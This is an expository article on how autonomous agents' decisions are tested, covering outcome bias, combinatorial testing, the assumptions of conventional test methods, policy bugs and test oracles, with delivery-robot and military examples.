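# Testing the Decisions of Autonomous Agents

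## What does it mean to test an agent's decisions?

An autonomous agent is a system that receives a goal and decides how to reach it with little human intervention. Driverless cars, undersea survey vehicles and software assistants built on language models all fit this description to some degree. Testing an agent means running it under chosen conditions and collecting evidence about how it behaves. Much of this is ordinary engineering, such as checking that motors turn and messages arrive, but testing the agent's decisions is less familiar. With a human-driven truck, the maker tests the vehicle and somebody else trains and licenses the driver, whereas the people who build and test a self-driving truck have to do both jobs.

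Sparrow, Tate and colleagues (2018) write in *Assessing the Quality of Decision-making by Autonomous Systems* that armed forces used to rely on human training and common sense to avoid certain mistakes, but now need explicit evidence from testing that autonomous systems will avoid them. The US Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) describes this change as a transfer of responsibility for safety from the user to the designer, developer and tester.

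### Automated and autonomous systems

An anti-lock braking system decides whether to pump a car's brakes by comparing the reading of an easily understood sensor with a threshold, so a tester can move the reading across the threshold and watch whether the brakes respond. Sparrow and colleagues contrast this system with those that take in many kinds of input at once and maintain a *world model*, an internal record of the surroundings and of the system itself. These systems work out possible courses of action instead of picking from a fixed list, and nobody can follow their choice as a sequence of logical steps.

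Engineers usually call the brakes automated and reserve the word autonomous for systems that compose their own plans. The Defense Science Board (2016), a committee that advises the Pentagon, made this distinction. Under its definition, quoted in C4ISRNET (2016), a system is automated if it follows prescriptive rules that permit no deviation. An autonomous system must be able to "independently compose and select among different courses of action" based on what it knows about the world, itself and the situation.

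Other writers distinguish autonomous from automated machines partly by their surroundings. Leahy, Asgari and colleagues (2024), in *Grand Challenges in the Verification of Autonomous Systems*, class a robot in an assembly plant as automated even if it runs unattended and with some intelligence, because the plant controls its surroundings so strictly that engineers can predict everything it will do. On this view, the same robot might count as autonomous in a home kitchen. A machine with limited intelligence can also count as autonomous if it makes its own decisions in complex surroundings.

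Leahy and colleagues acknowledge that no definition of autonomy is generally accepted. For testers, the exact definition matters less than whether they can test every situation the system might meet. Sparrow and colleagues count anti-lock brakes as an autonomous capability, but one that makes no new demands on testers because its *state space*, the set of all possible combinations of inputs, memory, environment and mission, is small. Roske, Kohlberg and Wagner (2012) make a similar distinction in *Autonomous Systems Challenges to Test and Evaluation*, writing that "Testing Elevators isn't the Challenge". As carmakers add sensors and let software combine the readings to steer, accelerate and brake, the state space grows until exhaustive testing is no longer feasible.

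### The tester's vocabulary

Suppose a company builds a delivery robot for a small town, and its written requirements include stopping at least two metres from any pedestrian. *Verification* checks whether the robot meets its stated requirements, while *validation* checks whether it does what its users need in their real setting. The robot could meet every written requirement and still fail validation if, for example, half the customers live up a flight of steps and the requirements don't include climbing them.

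Either check needs a *test oracle*, which is any procedure for telling whether the behaviour in a test was acceptable. A table of right answers is enough for a pocket calculator, and a tape measure is enough for the two-metre rule. Nobody has such a table for the robot's choice of route, and Leahy and colleagues consider defining a "correct" decision a challenge in itself when an agent may have to act on very little information about its surroundings.

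Test results also hold only for certain conditions. The car industry declares the conditions under which a driving system should work, such as roads, weather and hours, and calls them the system's *operational design domain*. The delivery robot's might be "pavements in one town, in daylight, without snow". Leahy and colleagues want to extend the idea to less orderly places such as people's homes, where situations vary in ways that road engineers never had to specify.

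A test result does not by itself settle whether to use the system. In *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control*, Richard, Frase and colleagues (2026) distinguish three activities that people often conflate in everyday speech. Testing produces data about behaviour under stated conditions. Evaluation judges those data against stated criteria. For example, a test can record which way the robot turned, and evaluation then judges whether the turn was a good one. Finally, an authority, typically outside the test organisation, decides whether to field the system by weighing that judgement against operational need, cost and schedule.

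### From perceiving to selecting

Military writers often describe decision-making as a loop of observing, orienting, deciding and acting (the OODA loop). Sparrow and colleagues use a shorter sequence in which the agent perceives, reasons and selects a course of action. They chose "select" over "decide" because the agent makes decisions throughout the sequence, and the choice of an action is only the last. A person looking at a street simply sees a dog, but a machine has to determine whether a sensor signal indicates an object, what kind of object, and how many. Somebody had to program or train each of these decisions into it.

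The delivery robot might perceive a sign saying that a bridge is open, reason that the bridge will stay open for the next 15 minutes, and select the route across it. An error at any of these steps could make a parcel late. Sparrow and colleagues therefore call a choice bad only if it conflicts with the mission's goals and priorities even though the system's understanding of the world is complete and correct. By this definition, a robot that misreads the sign and sets off for a closed bridge has perceived badly but selected well, given what it believed.

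Roske and colleagues divided the work slightly differently and graded each part by how hard it is to test. They called perception "semi-tough", because testers can compare what the machine perceives with the ground truth. They worried little about testing how the machine carries out a chosen action, since speed, power and fatigue have traditional measures. They called decision-making "tough" and noted that it has no ground truth to compare with.

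Two more terms describe decisions in sequence. An agent's *policy* is the rule, written by a programmer or learned from data, by which it picks an action in each situation. A *trajectory* is the whole sequence of situations and actions in one run, in which every action can change what the agent faces next. *Agent Evaluation Without Ground Truth* (2026) offers a compact way to score one. If a run contains m decisions, let dᵢ be 1 when the i-th decision is correct and 0 when it is not. The quality of the run is then

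Q = c₁d₁ + c₂d₂ + … + cₘdₘ,

where each weight c expresses how much that decision counts. For a coding agent that pushes changes to a live service, Q can be the number of changes that were safe improvements. The addition is trivial once somebody has filled in the ones and zeros.

### A good decision and a good outcome

The obvious way to fill them in is to look at how things turned out, and it is unreliable. Suppose the delivery robot has two ways to reach a customer and must commit before it can see the bridge. The bridge route takes 10 minutes if the bridge is open and 60 if it is closed. The road always takes 20. If the bridge is open with probability p, the bridge route takes on average

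10p + 60(1 − p) = 60 − 50p minutes.

At p = 0.9 the bridge route averages 15 minutes, so it is the right choice for a robot that should keep its average delivery time short. It is still the right choice on the one occasion in ten when the bridge is closed and the parcel arrives 40 minutes later than it would have by road. At p = 0.7 the bridge route averages 25 minutes and the road is the right choice, although a robot that wrongly heads for the bridge will still arrive sooner than by road seven times in ten. The two routes have the same average time at p = 0.8, so a sensible policy is to take the bridge whenever its chance of being open, given the available information, is above 0.8.

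A tester who graded these decisions by their results would fail the good one 10% of the time and pass the bad one 70% of the time. A single delivery also gives little evidence about the odds, because the bridge is nearly as likely to be open at p = 0.7 as at p = 0.9.

*Decision quality* therefore means how good a choice was given the goal and what the agent could know when it chose. If the goal is to deliver medicine within half an hour, the road is right even at p = 0.9, because the bridge route would miss the deadline one time in ten and the road never would. What the agent could know also matters. Suppose the town publishes the state of the bridge and the robot can check it without losing time. Taking the bridge when it is open and the road when it is closed averages 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 20 = 11 minutes, compared with 15 minutes for always taking the bridge. So a robot that could have checked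 but didn't has decided badly, even if it finds the bridge open.

The arithmetic is an instance of expected utility. An agent that follows this rule assigns a probability to each way the world might be and a value to each result, and prefers the option with the highest probability-weighted average value. In *Sensitivity to Subjective Expected Utility Maximization*, Helzner (2026) uses the rule as a stated standard for judging the choices of language models, without arguing that it is the only correct theory of rational choice. The objection to judging decisions by their outcomes does not depend on its being the only correct theory. Helzner holds that an answer key based on outcomes measures the wrong thing unless strong assumptions hold, such as the decision maker having proper incentives and enough information to learn the true probabilities.

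Decision analysts have long taken for granted that the quality of a decision is distinct from its outcome. The psychologist Ward Edwards wrote in 1984, "A decision is therefore a bet". Baron and Hershey (1988) quote him in *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, then show that other people often fail to keep the two apart. They gave 20 students descriptions of medical decisions, including a physician's decision to go ahead with a heart operation that kills 8% of patients. The students rated the decision itself on a scale from −3 to 3. Their average rating was 0.85 when the patient lived and −0.05 when the patient died, with every other fact the same.

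Twenty students are a small sample, but the effect reappears in *Twin-2K-500* (2025), a dataset of answers from more than 2,000 people. They rated the decision to operate 1.66 on average after a success and 0.88 after a death. This was a more demanding test because the operation's risk was 8% in the story with the success and only 2% in the story with the death, so the safer decision got the lower average rating.

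Baron and Hershey name two legitimate uses for outcomes in judging decisions. When the judge has no better source, a bad result can be a clue to what the decision maker knew, so an accident is a fair reason to open an inquiry. Results also help estimate the odds when similar decisions recur. For example, a robot that has found the bridge closed on 30 of 100 trips should stop acting as if p were 0.9. If the judge already knows both the odds and what the agent knew, the result of one choice provides no further information for grading it.

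Agents can misjudge their own decisions in the same way. Some language-model agents write a lesson after each run and read it before the next. In *Lessons from Luck*, Nakayashiki (2026) built 256 artificial tasks. Each task had two tools, and one had been clearly more reliable over at least 180 logged runs. In a scripted run, the agent chose the more reliable tool, but that tool failed by chance. A model wrote a lesson from that run. A fresh session of the same model then saw the full log and said which tool it would use next. It named the worse tool 11.6% of the time when it had the lesson in memory, compared with 0.4% when it had an irrelevant note instead.

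Six of the eleven models in the average showed a clear effect, while GPT-6.1 Sol and two Claude models, Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5, stayed with the better tool throughout this comparison. Most of the effect came from tasks whose log did not state that failures were independent. In those tasks, an agent could reasonably switch because it guessed that the tool had broken. Adding three sentences to the lesson-writing instruction, telling the model to judge the decision by what the agent knew before the outcome, lowered the rate to 7.5%.

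### Where the question came from

The question took its present form in June 2018 at the Institute for Defense Analyses (IDA), a nonprofit that does research for the US government. The Pentagon's office for developmental testing had sponsored IDA to develop methods for assessing machine decisions, and Sparrow and colleagues mostly described what was missing. Testers couldn't list all the states of an advanced system or draw a trustworthy sample of them, so they would need instruments that show what the machine perceived and concluded. The literature contained ways to measure decisions in a specific scenario, but no theory for assessing their quality in general.

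An Uber test car had killed a pedestrian a few months earlier, and early reports suggested that the car had detected the person but taken no evasive action. Sparrow and colleagues could think of explanations at every stage. The car might have taken the pedestrian for a plastic bag, or predicted that the road would be clear in time, or recognised the hazard correctly and left the response to the safety driver. An investigator could not tell from the death alone which of these had happened.

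Pentagon work on the subject continued in June 2025, when Jordan and Sparrow (2025) presented guidance on testing in *Early and Developmental Test and Evaluation of AI-Enabled Systems*. The Department of Defense guidebook on autonomous systems followed in September. The guidebook lists as a key challenge the lack of an operator in continuous control, which leaves the machine to run the whole OODA (observe, orient, decide, act) loop itself. It does not cover automatic systems without complex rules.

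By then language models had renewed interest in the question. A language-model agent combines a model with software that supplies memory, tools and a control loop, so that it can take many steps towards a goal. In June 2026 the US Department of War launched Agent Network, a programme in which such agents are to scan intelligence and operational systems continuously and present commanders with options. The department promised rigorous testing. Two months later Richard and colleagues examined how much confidence in such agents present testing methods could justify. They reviewed 240 documented testing practices and identified eight underlying assumptions, all of which hold less well for these agents.

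Richard and colleagues treat the trajectory as the unit of behaviour, because an agent can take an unsafe step and still reach a correct final answer. They also distinguish the model from the agent built around it, and the agent from the deployed system in which several agents and their human operators work together. Evidence about the model does not necessarily apply to the agent. For example, a model that picks the right tool when asked a single question may, when run as an agent, base its tenth choice on an error in its third.

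## Which assumptions of conventional testing does autonomy break?

Testers can almost never try every case. A limited set of tests supports a conclusion about untested cases only if those cases resemble the tested ones. Conventional engineering has several ways of making that likely. They work well for lifts and payroll software, but most depend on conditions that an autonomous agent may not meet.

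### How a few tests can stand for many

Conventional testing starts from requirements. Leahy and colleagues give the example of a vehicle that must have less than one accident per million hours of daylight driving on major highways. To check this directly, the maker would have to drive the unverified vehicle on public roads for a very long time. Engineers of conventional systems instead work out how reliable the sensors, actuators and control system must each be for the whole vehicle to meet the target.

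For a single requirement, testers divide the possible inputs into *equivalence classes*, sets of inputs they expect the system to treat alike. Suppose the delivery robot must refuse parcels heavier than 10 kilograms. Parcels up to the limit form one class and heavier parcels another, so one parcel from each class can represent the rest of its class. In boundary value analysis, testers add cases at the edges of the classes, such as 9.9, 10 and 10.1 kilograms, where a programmer may have written "less than" instead of "at most".

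Test results hold only for the version tested, so makers freeze its configuration and repeat the relevant tests when they declare a change. *A Reference Architecture for Autonomous Networks* (Sifakis, Li and colleagues, 2025) points out that the car industry already breaks this rule by automatically updating the critical software of autonomous vehicles after certification.

Testers also check a system's parts before the whole. If the robot's brakes and distance sensor have each passed, testers only have to look for faults in how the two interact when they test them together. Software engineers call this a test pyramid because it has many component tests at the base and fewer tests of the complete system at the top.

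### Twenty factors at five levels

Some faults appear only when several conditions coincide. The robot may brake well on flat ground in rain and on a dry slope, but poorly on a slope in rain. The Department of Defense lists ten weather factors that could affect an autonomous system, from humidity to sun angle, along with terrain, traffic, wildlife, adversaries and teammates. It estimates that there are billions to trillions of possible combinations.

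Twenty factors with five levels each already exceed that range, with

5²⁰ ≈ 9.5 × 10¹³ combinations.

A computer that simulated one combination per second would take about three million years to finish. At a million per second it would take three years, but adding ten more factors would multiply the number of combinations by almost ten million.

Combinatorial testing avoids most of this work by testing every combination of values within each small group of factors, instead of across all factors. The simplest version covers pairs. Twenty factors form 190 pairs, and each pair can take 25 combinations of values, for a total of 4,750. Each test covers 190 of these, one for each pair, so covering them all takes at least 25 tests. In practice, a few dozen are enough.

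Pairwise testing finds every fault that depends on one or two factors. To learn how many faults depend on more, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) studied software failures between 1999 and 2004. According to NIST's *Combinatorial Methods for Trust and Assurance*, one or two factors caused most failures, progressively fewer involved three, four or more, and nearly all involved at most six. In several later case studies, tests of all four-way to six-way combinations found every fault that exhaustive testing found. NIST therefore calls such testing "effectively exhaustive", but acknowledges that it can't guarantee finding every defect.

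The saving is enormous even at six factors. Covering all six-way combinations in the example takes at least 5⁶ = 15,625 tests. There are about 606 million such combinations to cover, and a random test has a 1 in 15,625 chance of containing any particular one. The expected number still missing after N random tests is

606,000,000 × (1 − 1/15,625)ᴺ,

which falls below one at about N = 316,000. Some suite of that size must therefore miss none of them, and at one test per second it would take less than four days.

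This result holds only if the testers know the factors and can set them, and if the failures come from only a few factors interacting. The choice of five levels also relies on each level being an equivalence class. If "light rain" is one level, the robot has to treat all light rain in much the same way.

### Decisions that depend on earlier decisions

An agent that acts in many steps weakens both conditions. Suppose the delivery robot makes 20 decisions on a trip and has five options each time. Even from the same starting conditions, it can follow 5²⁰ different sequences, the same 9.5 × 10¹³ as before. The tester can choose the weather and the parcel, but the robot's first six turns determine which street it is in when it makes the seventh.

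A failure can therefore depend on a long history. The robot might run out of power on the bridge only because it carried a heavy parcel, avoided a street market, climbed a hill, waited at a crossing, turned back from a blocked path, passed a charging point and met a headwind. A test suite that covers every combination of six conditions might not include this combination of seven. NIST's evidence comes from failures in ordinary programs, including 15 years of recalls of medical-device software. Testers would need new evidence before relying on the same limit of six for a long chain of decisions.

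The factors themselves may also be unknown at the start. Some agents choose which databases or sensors to consult during a run, so a tester who changes one condition may also change what the agent reads. Richard and colleagues note that this makes it harder to attribute a result to the changed condition.

Combinatorial testing can still be useful for agents. NIST's *Autonomous Systems* describes traditional testing and formal methods as even harder to apply to autonomous systems than to ordinary ones, but recommends combinatorial methods as "uniquely well suited" to their enormous input space. Its examples are conditions outside the vehicle, such as fog, pedestrians and road markings, many of which testers can vary. *Combinatorial Testing Applications for Artificial Intelligence Metacognition* (Lanus and Freeman, 2025) proposes using these methods to map a model's operating envelope and recognise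 when the model is leaving it. A map of tested conditions is valuable even when it does not show that testing has covered everything the agent might do.

### The exploding state space

Sparrow and colleagues describe the wider problem as a "state-space explosion". Fast processors and cheap memory have let designers build agents with far more possible states than earlier machines. The number of states grows even faster when people share in the agent's decisions, because testers must also consider what those people might do.

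Autonomous agents are difficult to test partly because of size, but also because their software contains feedback loops and often processes several streams of information in parallel. A small change in the input can produce a large change in behaviour. This undermines equivalence classes, because two almost identical situations may lead to different actions.

Random sampling does not solve the problem either. Pollsters can learn about millions of voters by questioning a thousand, but they need to know which population they are drawing from. Sparrow and colleagues point out that testers probably won't know how often an agent will meet each kind of situation, even if no adversary is trying to create difficult ones. When an agent continues to learn in service, even predicting which states it could reach is hard.

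Sparrow and colleagues conclude that traditional statistical methods such as design of experiments, in which testers vary several factors together according to a plan, can't guarantee adequate coverage. Pentagon regulations nevertheless require scientific test methods, and the Department of Defense's 2025 guidebook recommends design of experiments for autonomous systems. These positions are compatible because testers can learn more from each trial in a planned experiment than in a haphazard one, and can identify the factors that matter most, even though the experiment doesn't establish how the agent would behave in a combination of circumstances outside the plan.

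### Uncertainty and context

Leahy and colleagues argue that autonomous systems are hard to verify for two related reasons, uncertainty and context. They use "uncertainty" mainly to mean a lack of knowledge. Engineers often verify a system against a model of its surroundings, which can't include anything they don't know about. The model may also become wrong if the surroundings change, operators take the system somewhere new, or the system itself alters its surroundings. For example, if the delivery robot often blocks a narrow pavement, pedestrians may start walking in the road.

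Context includes the legal, ethical and social expectations that apply to a decision. Designers of conventional systems usually deal with these in advance and leave them out of verification. That becomes harder when the machine makes the decision, because whether its behaviour is acceptable depends on the circumstances at that moment. A healthcare robot might correctly recognise that a patient needs help, but it would also have to choose the kind of help, explain it suitably and judge whether to involve someone else.

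People usually expect each other to do something "reasonable" in such a situation, which Leahy and colleagues consider very difficult to express as requirements. This difficulty affects every method that starts from requirements. If nobody can state what the healthcare robot should do, testers can't divide its situations into classes, find the boundaries between them or set a pass mark.

### Eight assumptions in 240 practices

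Richard and colleagues searched more systematically for the assumptions behind established methods. They screened 26 documents on testing, assuring or certifying autonomous systems and systems that use AI, mostly from major Western military organisations. They found 240 practices, counting a practice if a document made clear what testers examine, at what stage and against which criterion. They then identified the assumptions each method relies on about the system under test, keeping only those that the description stated or directly implied. They compared the resulting eight assumptions with seven properties of language-model agents, including persistent memory and open-ended action.

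Conventional testing makes three assumptions about what testers can specify in advance: that the system's relevant behaviour is bounded and can be divided into classes, that testers can specify its inputs, and that they know which tools, databases and platforms it will use. These assumptions are weaker for an agent that composes its own actions, searches for its own information and gains new tools after testing.

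One of their examples shows how an equivalence class can fail. An agent advising a commander on where to send units first proposes moving a maintenance unit from one support area to another. It then proposes moving the unit that protects the main attack, one hour before the attack begins. Both proposals reassign a single unit, so a tester might put them in the same class and test only the first. But the second would leave the main force exposed at its most vulnerable moment.

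Another three assumptions concern stability. Testers assume that repeated trials under the same conditions are independent samples of one stable process, but variation early in an agent's run can affect everything that follows. They also assume that test evidence remains valid until someone declares a change, and that the system's objective stays fixed.

Test evidence can go out of date without any declared change to the agent. Richard and colleagues imagine an agent that maintains a picture of nearby ships while officers change shifts. It remembers its earlier inferences as well as its observations, and passes both to the next officer without distinguishing them. Its memory now affects its behaviour, but the software version is the same, so nothing prompts a new test. An agent that learns in service can change even more. The Department of Defense gives the example of a vehicle that gets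 stuck on fallen branches and learns to avoid brown surfaces. Testers would need to find out how it now behaves on other brown terrain, and their results would describe its behaviour only at the time of the test.

Testers cannot easily assume a fixed objective when an agent sets its own priorities. If the agent reorders its tasks after new intelligence arrives, it may be adapting as the commander intended, or it may have misunderstood the commander. Either can result in the same sequence of tasks.

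The last two assumptions concern systems made of several parts. The first is that component tests remain a reliable guide once the components are combined, which is doubtful when agents exchange messages they write during the run. The second is that a human supervisor has enough understanding, authority and time to prevent unacceptable behaviour.

The review is limited because Richard and colleagues inferred the strain on each assumption from the properties of agents and descriptions of methods, rather than measuring it by running tests. Most of the relevant literature also predates the deployment of such agents. The review therefore identifies where methods are vulnerable but not how often they fail. The documents are public and come mainly from the United States, Britain and NATO. Classified programmes may already have addressed some of the gaps, and experienced test teams may handle others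 in ways that formal documents don't record. The researchers also interviewed a dozen experts, but chose them through personal relationships.

### Where conventional testing is still enough

Testing was always selective, according to Richard and colleagues, since tests can reveal faults but can't prove that none remain. The Department of Defense says that coverage problems are not unique to autonomous systems, but that autonomy makes them far more difficult. Armed forces already accept explosives without exhaustive testing. According to Sparrow and colleagues, analyses typically limit the chance of a catastrophic failure to less than one in a million or one in ten million, and testing alone couldn't feasibly establish such low rates.

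The objection refutes any argument that agents are untestable merely because nobody can test every state. But testers still lack the reasons they had in conventional testing for trusting a selection of test cases. A tester can use a 7-kilogram parcel to learn how a program will handle a 6-kilogram one because the weight rule treats them alike. An agent's sensible proposal to move a maintenance unit is much weaker evidence about whether the agent will leave an attack unprotected.

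The objection is strongest for simple autonomous functions. Sparrow and colleagues concede that smart cruise control and hands-free parking, like anti-lock brakes, have state spaces small enough that they need no new approach to testing. A programme that adds only this kind of autonomy to an existing vehicle can use established methods. Sparrow and colleagues also think testing tools may keep pace as later systems become more capable.

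Sifakis and colleagues draw the boundary between static and dynamic controllers. A controller is static if its designers can work out in advance all its possible interactions with its surroundings, as they can for a thermostat, a lift or a flight controller. A chess program needs a dynamic controller, because nobody can prepare a reply to every possible game. Chess has fixed rules and complete information, so a machine can need a dynamic controller without facing an unpredictable world. Many agents also contain static parts. The delivery robot's maker, for example, can test its brakes conventionally and use newer methods only for its choice of route.

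For the dynamic parts, the eight assumptions weaken for different reasons. One is uncertainty, the lack of knowledge described above. Another is *openness*: new kinds of situation, input, tool or participant can appear after testing. A third is *decentralisation*, in which several agents share control and each acts on partial information. There is also *emergent behaviour*, which arises from interactions and does not appear when testers examine the parts alone. In a *human-machine team*, people and agents share perception, reasoning or choice.

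| Conventional assumption | What weakens it | Main source of difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviour has bounds and divides into classes | The agent composes its own actions | Uncertainty |
| Testers can specify the inputs | The agent chooses what to consult | Openness |
| Connections to tools and systems are fixed | New tools and participants appear | Openness |
| Repeated trials sample one stable process | Early variation affects later steps | Uncertainty |
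| Evidence lasts until a declared change | Memory and surroundings change | Uncertainty and openness |
| The objective stays fixed | The agent reorders its priorities | Uncertainty |
| Tests of parts predict the whole | Agents influence one another during a run | Decentralisation and emergence |
| A person can supervise effectively | The person lacks time or understanding | Human-machine teaming |

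## How can a tester recognise a good decision without knowing the best one?

A tester can grade the delivery robot's choice between the bridge and the road because there are only two routes and the tester knows the odds. Most agents choose among far more options, and nobody has worked out which is best. Software engineers call this lack of a known right answer the *oracle problem*. It is especially awkward for decisions because, if a tester could compute the best choice in every situation, the agent could use the same computation and would not need training.

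A tester who doesn't know the best choice can still show that a choice was bad by finding a better one. Most available methods are ways to find a better choice with little effort, or to argue that one must exist.

### A bug in a policy

Steinmetz, Fiser and colleagues (2022), in *Debugging a Policy*, turned this idea into a definition. Let V(π, s) be the value of following policy π from state s, and let V*(s) be the best value that any policy could achieve from there. The state s is a bug in π if

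|V(π, s) − V*(s)| > 0.

In words, some other policy would do better from s. The tester chooses what V measures. It can be the cost of reaching a goal, which is infinite if the policy never gets there. It can also be a 1 or 0 for whether the policy reaches the goal or avoids a failure. This measure may differ from the one used in training. For example, a driving policy learns to be quick as well as safe, but a tester may check only safety, because safety is essential and nobody expects a learned policy to always find the fastest journey.

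Earlier work on testing such policies counted every failure that a tester could provoke. Under the new definition, a crash that no policy could have avoided is not a bug, because V(π, s) equals V*(s). Jain, Sherbakov and colleagues (2025), in *Policy Safety Testing in Non-Deterministic Planning*, contrast a car that cannot avoid being hit by another object with a car that has a bug because it accelerates towards a wall. Eniser, Gros and colleagues (2022), in *Metamorphic Relations via Relaxations*, trained a policy to land a simulated spacecraft and tested it from a wide range of positions. They then searched for safe landings from the positions where it crashed and found that at least half of the crashes were unavoidable.

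A bug state is one from which something eventually goes wrong. The policy's action in that state may be sensible, and finding the faulty step is a separate task. Steinmetz and colleagues use a loop of two states to show why testers would miss some failures if they called a state a bug only when the action taken there is not part of any optimal policy.

A robot in one of two adjoining rooms has to leave the building. Each room has an exit and a door to the other room, and the only objective is to get out eventually. From either room, going next door is compatible with an optimal policy, since the robot can use the exit there. But a policy that always goes next door never leaves the building, even though each of its choices belongs to some optimal policy. Its value is 0 in both rooms and the best value is 1, so both states are bugs. Checking single actions would miss them because the objective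 ignores the number of steps. If the objective were to leave in as few steps as possible, the check would catch the problem, because leaving directly takes one step and going next door first takes two.

The definition assumes that the policy receives the whole state as input. If an agent sees only part of its surroundings, it is fairer to compare it with policies that see no more than it does. Otherwise a tester would blame the agent for not knowing what was behind a closed door.

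### Why confirming a bug takes a better plan

Suppose a warehouse robot takes 25 minutes to collect an order. The tester doesn't know the shortest possible time, but a planning program has found a way to do the job in 20 minutes. A quick calculation that ignores traffic from other robots shows that no plan can take less than 12. The best plan must therefore take between 12 minutes, the *optimistic bound*, and 20 minutes, the *pessimistic bound*.

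The shortest time is therefore between 12 and 20 minutes, so the robot wastes at least 25 − 20 = 5 minutes and at most 25 − 12 = 13. The 20-minute plan proves that the state is a bug. Without that plan, the shortest time could be anything from 12 to 25 minutes, and if it were 25, the robot's policy would be perfect. Neither raising the lower bound from 12 to 24 nor finding a 30-minute plan would rule that out.

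The general argument has three steps. Let h be an optimistic bound on the cost and H a pessimistic one.

1. The tester knows that h ≤ V*(s) ≤ H. The tester also knows that V*(s) ≤ V(π, s), because the policy's own behaviour is one way of doing the task.
2. To confirm a bug, the tester has to rule out V*(s) = V(π, s).
3. If H is not below V(π, s), then V*(s) = V(π, s) is consistent with everything in step 1, and the tester can't rule it out. If H is below V(π, s), then V*(s) ≤ H < V(π, s), and the state is certainly a bug.

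Bounds can confirm a bug only if the tester has a better plan. Without one, an optimistic bound still limits how large the gap can be, and it rules out a bug if it rises to 25 minutes.

This was a disappointing result, because planning researchers have put a great deal of work into optimistic bounds. Steinmetz and colleagues therefore tried to use them to compare two states. Suppose the robot takes 15 minutes from state s₀ and 25 from state s. If the shortest possible time can't have risen by as much as 10 minutes between the two, the robot must waste more time from s than from s₀, and s must be a bug. The most that the shortest time can have risen is H(s) − h(s₀). But the robot's time from s₀ is at least h(s₀), so whenever this argument works,

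V(π, s) > V(π, s₀) + H(s) − h(s₀) ≥ H(s).

The tester already had a better plan for s, so the comparison was unnecessary. Steinmetz and colleagues prove that the other ways of combining such bounds across two states also add nothing.

Their practical oracles therefore look for better plans. One uses Aras, a program that tries to improve an existing plan. Another tries every sequence of up to two actions and then runs the tested policy from the resulting state, where it may do better. Steinmetz and colleagues tried the oracles on neural-network policies for standard planning problems. The two-action search recognised 97.8% of the states from which the policy failed to reach a reachable goal in a parcel-transport problem, but only 19.8% in a problem about visiting the cells of a grid. For plans that reached the goal but weren't optimal, they mostly couldn't measure what share of the bugs the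 oracles had missed, because computing the optimal plans was infeasible.

### How hard it is to find the optimum

Computer scientists usually model sequential decisions as a *Markov decision process*. At each step the agent sees the state and picks an action, and the next state depends partly on chance. In *The Complexity of Markov Decision Processes*, Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis (1987) showed that computing an optimal policy is complete for the class P if the agent always sees the full state. A computer can solve any problem in P in polynomial time, meaning that the time grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's size. Because the problem is complete for P, using many processors at once probably wouldn't speed up the solution greatly.

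*Complexity of Probabilistic Planning under Average Rewards* notes that this result applies only to processes whose description lists every state. Such a list is impractical for a system with many factors, so engineers would describe the system more compactly, by its factors. *Complexity of finite-horizon Markov decision process problems* (2000) reports that with a very compact description, the optimal policy is provably not computable in polynomial time.

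Partial observation makes the best action harder to find, because it can depend on everything the agent has seen so far. Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis proved that this version of the problem is PSPACE-complete, which places it among the hardest problems that a computer can solve with polynomial memory. Nobody has found a polynomial-time method for any of them. If there is no limit on the number of steps, whether a good enough policy exists is undecidable, so no program can answer it in every case. Even grading a given policy is hard. According to *The Complexity of Optimal Small Policies*, calculating the expected reward of a small policy in a partly observed process is complete for PP, a class between NP and PSPACE. Testers instead estimate the reward by running the policy many times and averaging the results, which introduces sampling error.

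When several agents share control and each has only its own observations, finding the best plan is NEXP-hard, even if the agents act for fewer steps than there are states. Some problems in NEXP provably have no polynomial-time algorithm, so this one has none either, whether or not P equals PSPACE.

These results describe the worst case, and a less demanding objective can be much easier to test. Jain and colleagues checked only whether a policy could have stayed safe, and their search for a safe alternative often finished very quickly. They also tried restricting the search to policies that differ from the tested one in at most one decision per run. If this search succeeds, changing a single decision in a run would have been enough to stay safe. If it fails, there might still be a safe policy that changes more decisions.

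### Harder and easier versions of the same case

Mathematical software poses a similar oracle problem. A tester who doesn't know the sine of 37° can still check that a program gives the same answer for 143°, because the two sines are equal. A rule for how the results of two related tests must compare is called a *metamorphic relation*. Chen, Cheung and Yiu introduced metamorphic testing in 1998 to generate new test cases, and *Investigating Metamorphic Fuzz Oracle Enhancement via Large Language Models* (2026) describes it as a prominent remedy for the oracle problem.

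Eniser and colleagues apply the idea to policies by making a situation easier. In their highway simulation, a car has to reach the end of a two-lane road without hitting slower or faster traffic. Suppose the policy crashes in 2% of runs from a busy starting position s. The tester removes one of the cars ahead to get an easier position t, and the policy now crashes in 10% of runs. A policy could make the same driving decisions as before, as though the missing car were still there, and crash at most 2% of the time. The tested policy is therefore worse than it needs to be from t. If P(π, s) is the policy's probability of failure and P*(s) is the lowest probability that any policy could achieve, then

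P*(t) ≤ P*(s) ≤ P(π, s) < P(π, t).

The tester uses the policy's own performance in the hard case as the benchmark, instead of a better plan. Comparing the two states works where optimistic and pessimistic bounds added nothing, because the tester adds the fact that t is easier than s. The comparison is valid only if t really is easier. This holds in the simulation, where the other drivers keep a constant speed and never change lanes, but on a real road removing one car might encourage another to speed up.

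The highway was small enough for Eniser and colleagues to compute every bug exactly. After 24 hours of testing, their oracle had found an average of 553.2 of the 588.7 bugs among the tested states, or 94%. The changes had to be small, because if they make a state much harder, the policy fails the harder version too and the tester learns nothing.

Eniser and colleagues estimated each failure probability from 50 runs and compared a state with up to 500 harder versions. With so many comparisons of rough estimates, chance alone can make a harder version look safer than the original, and they leave proper confidence bounds to later work. They also tried a faster check that fixes the random events in advance and runs the policy once on each version. This check resembles grading a decision by its outcome, but in the spacecraft simulation, 98% of the failures it flagged also counted as bugs when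 they estimated the probabilities.

*Gimitest* (2026) reused the method on Cart Pole, a standard exercise in which a cart moves to keep a pole upright. It found more than 100 cases in which the policy balanced the pole from a larger tilt but failed from a smaller one. The assumption that a smaller tilt is easier is weaker than the one about traffic. If the pole is already swinging to the left, starting with it tilted further to the right may give the cart more time to react.

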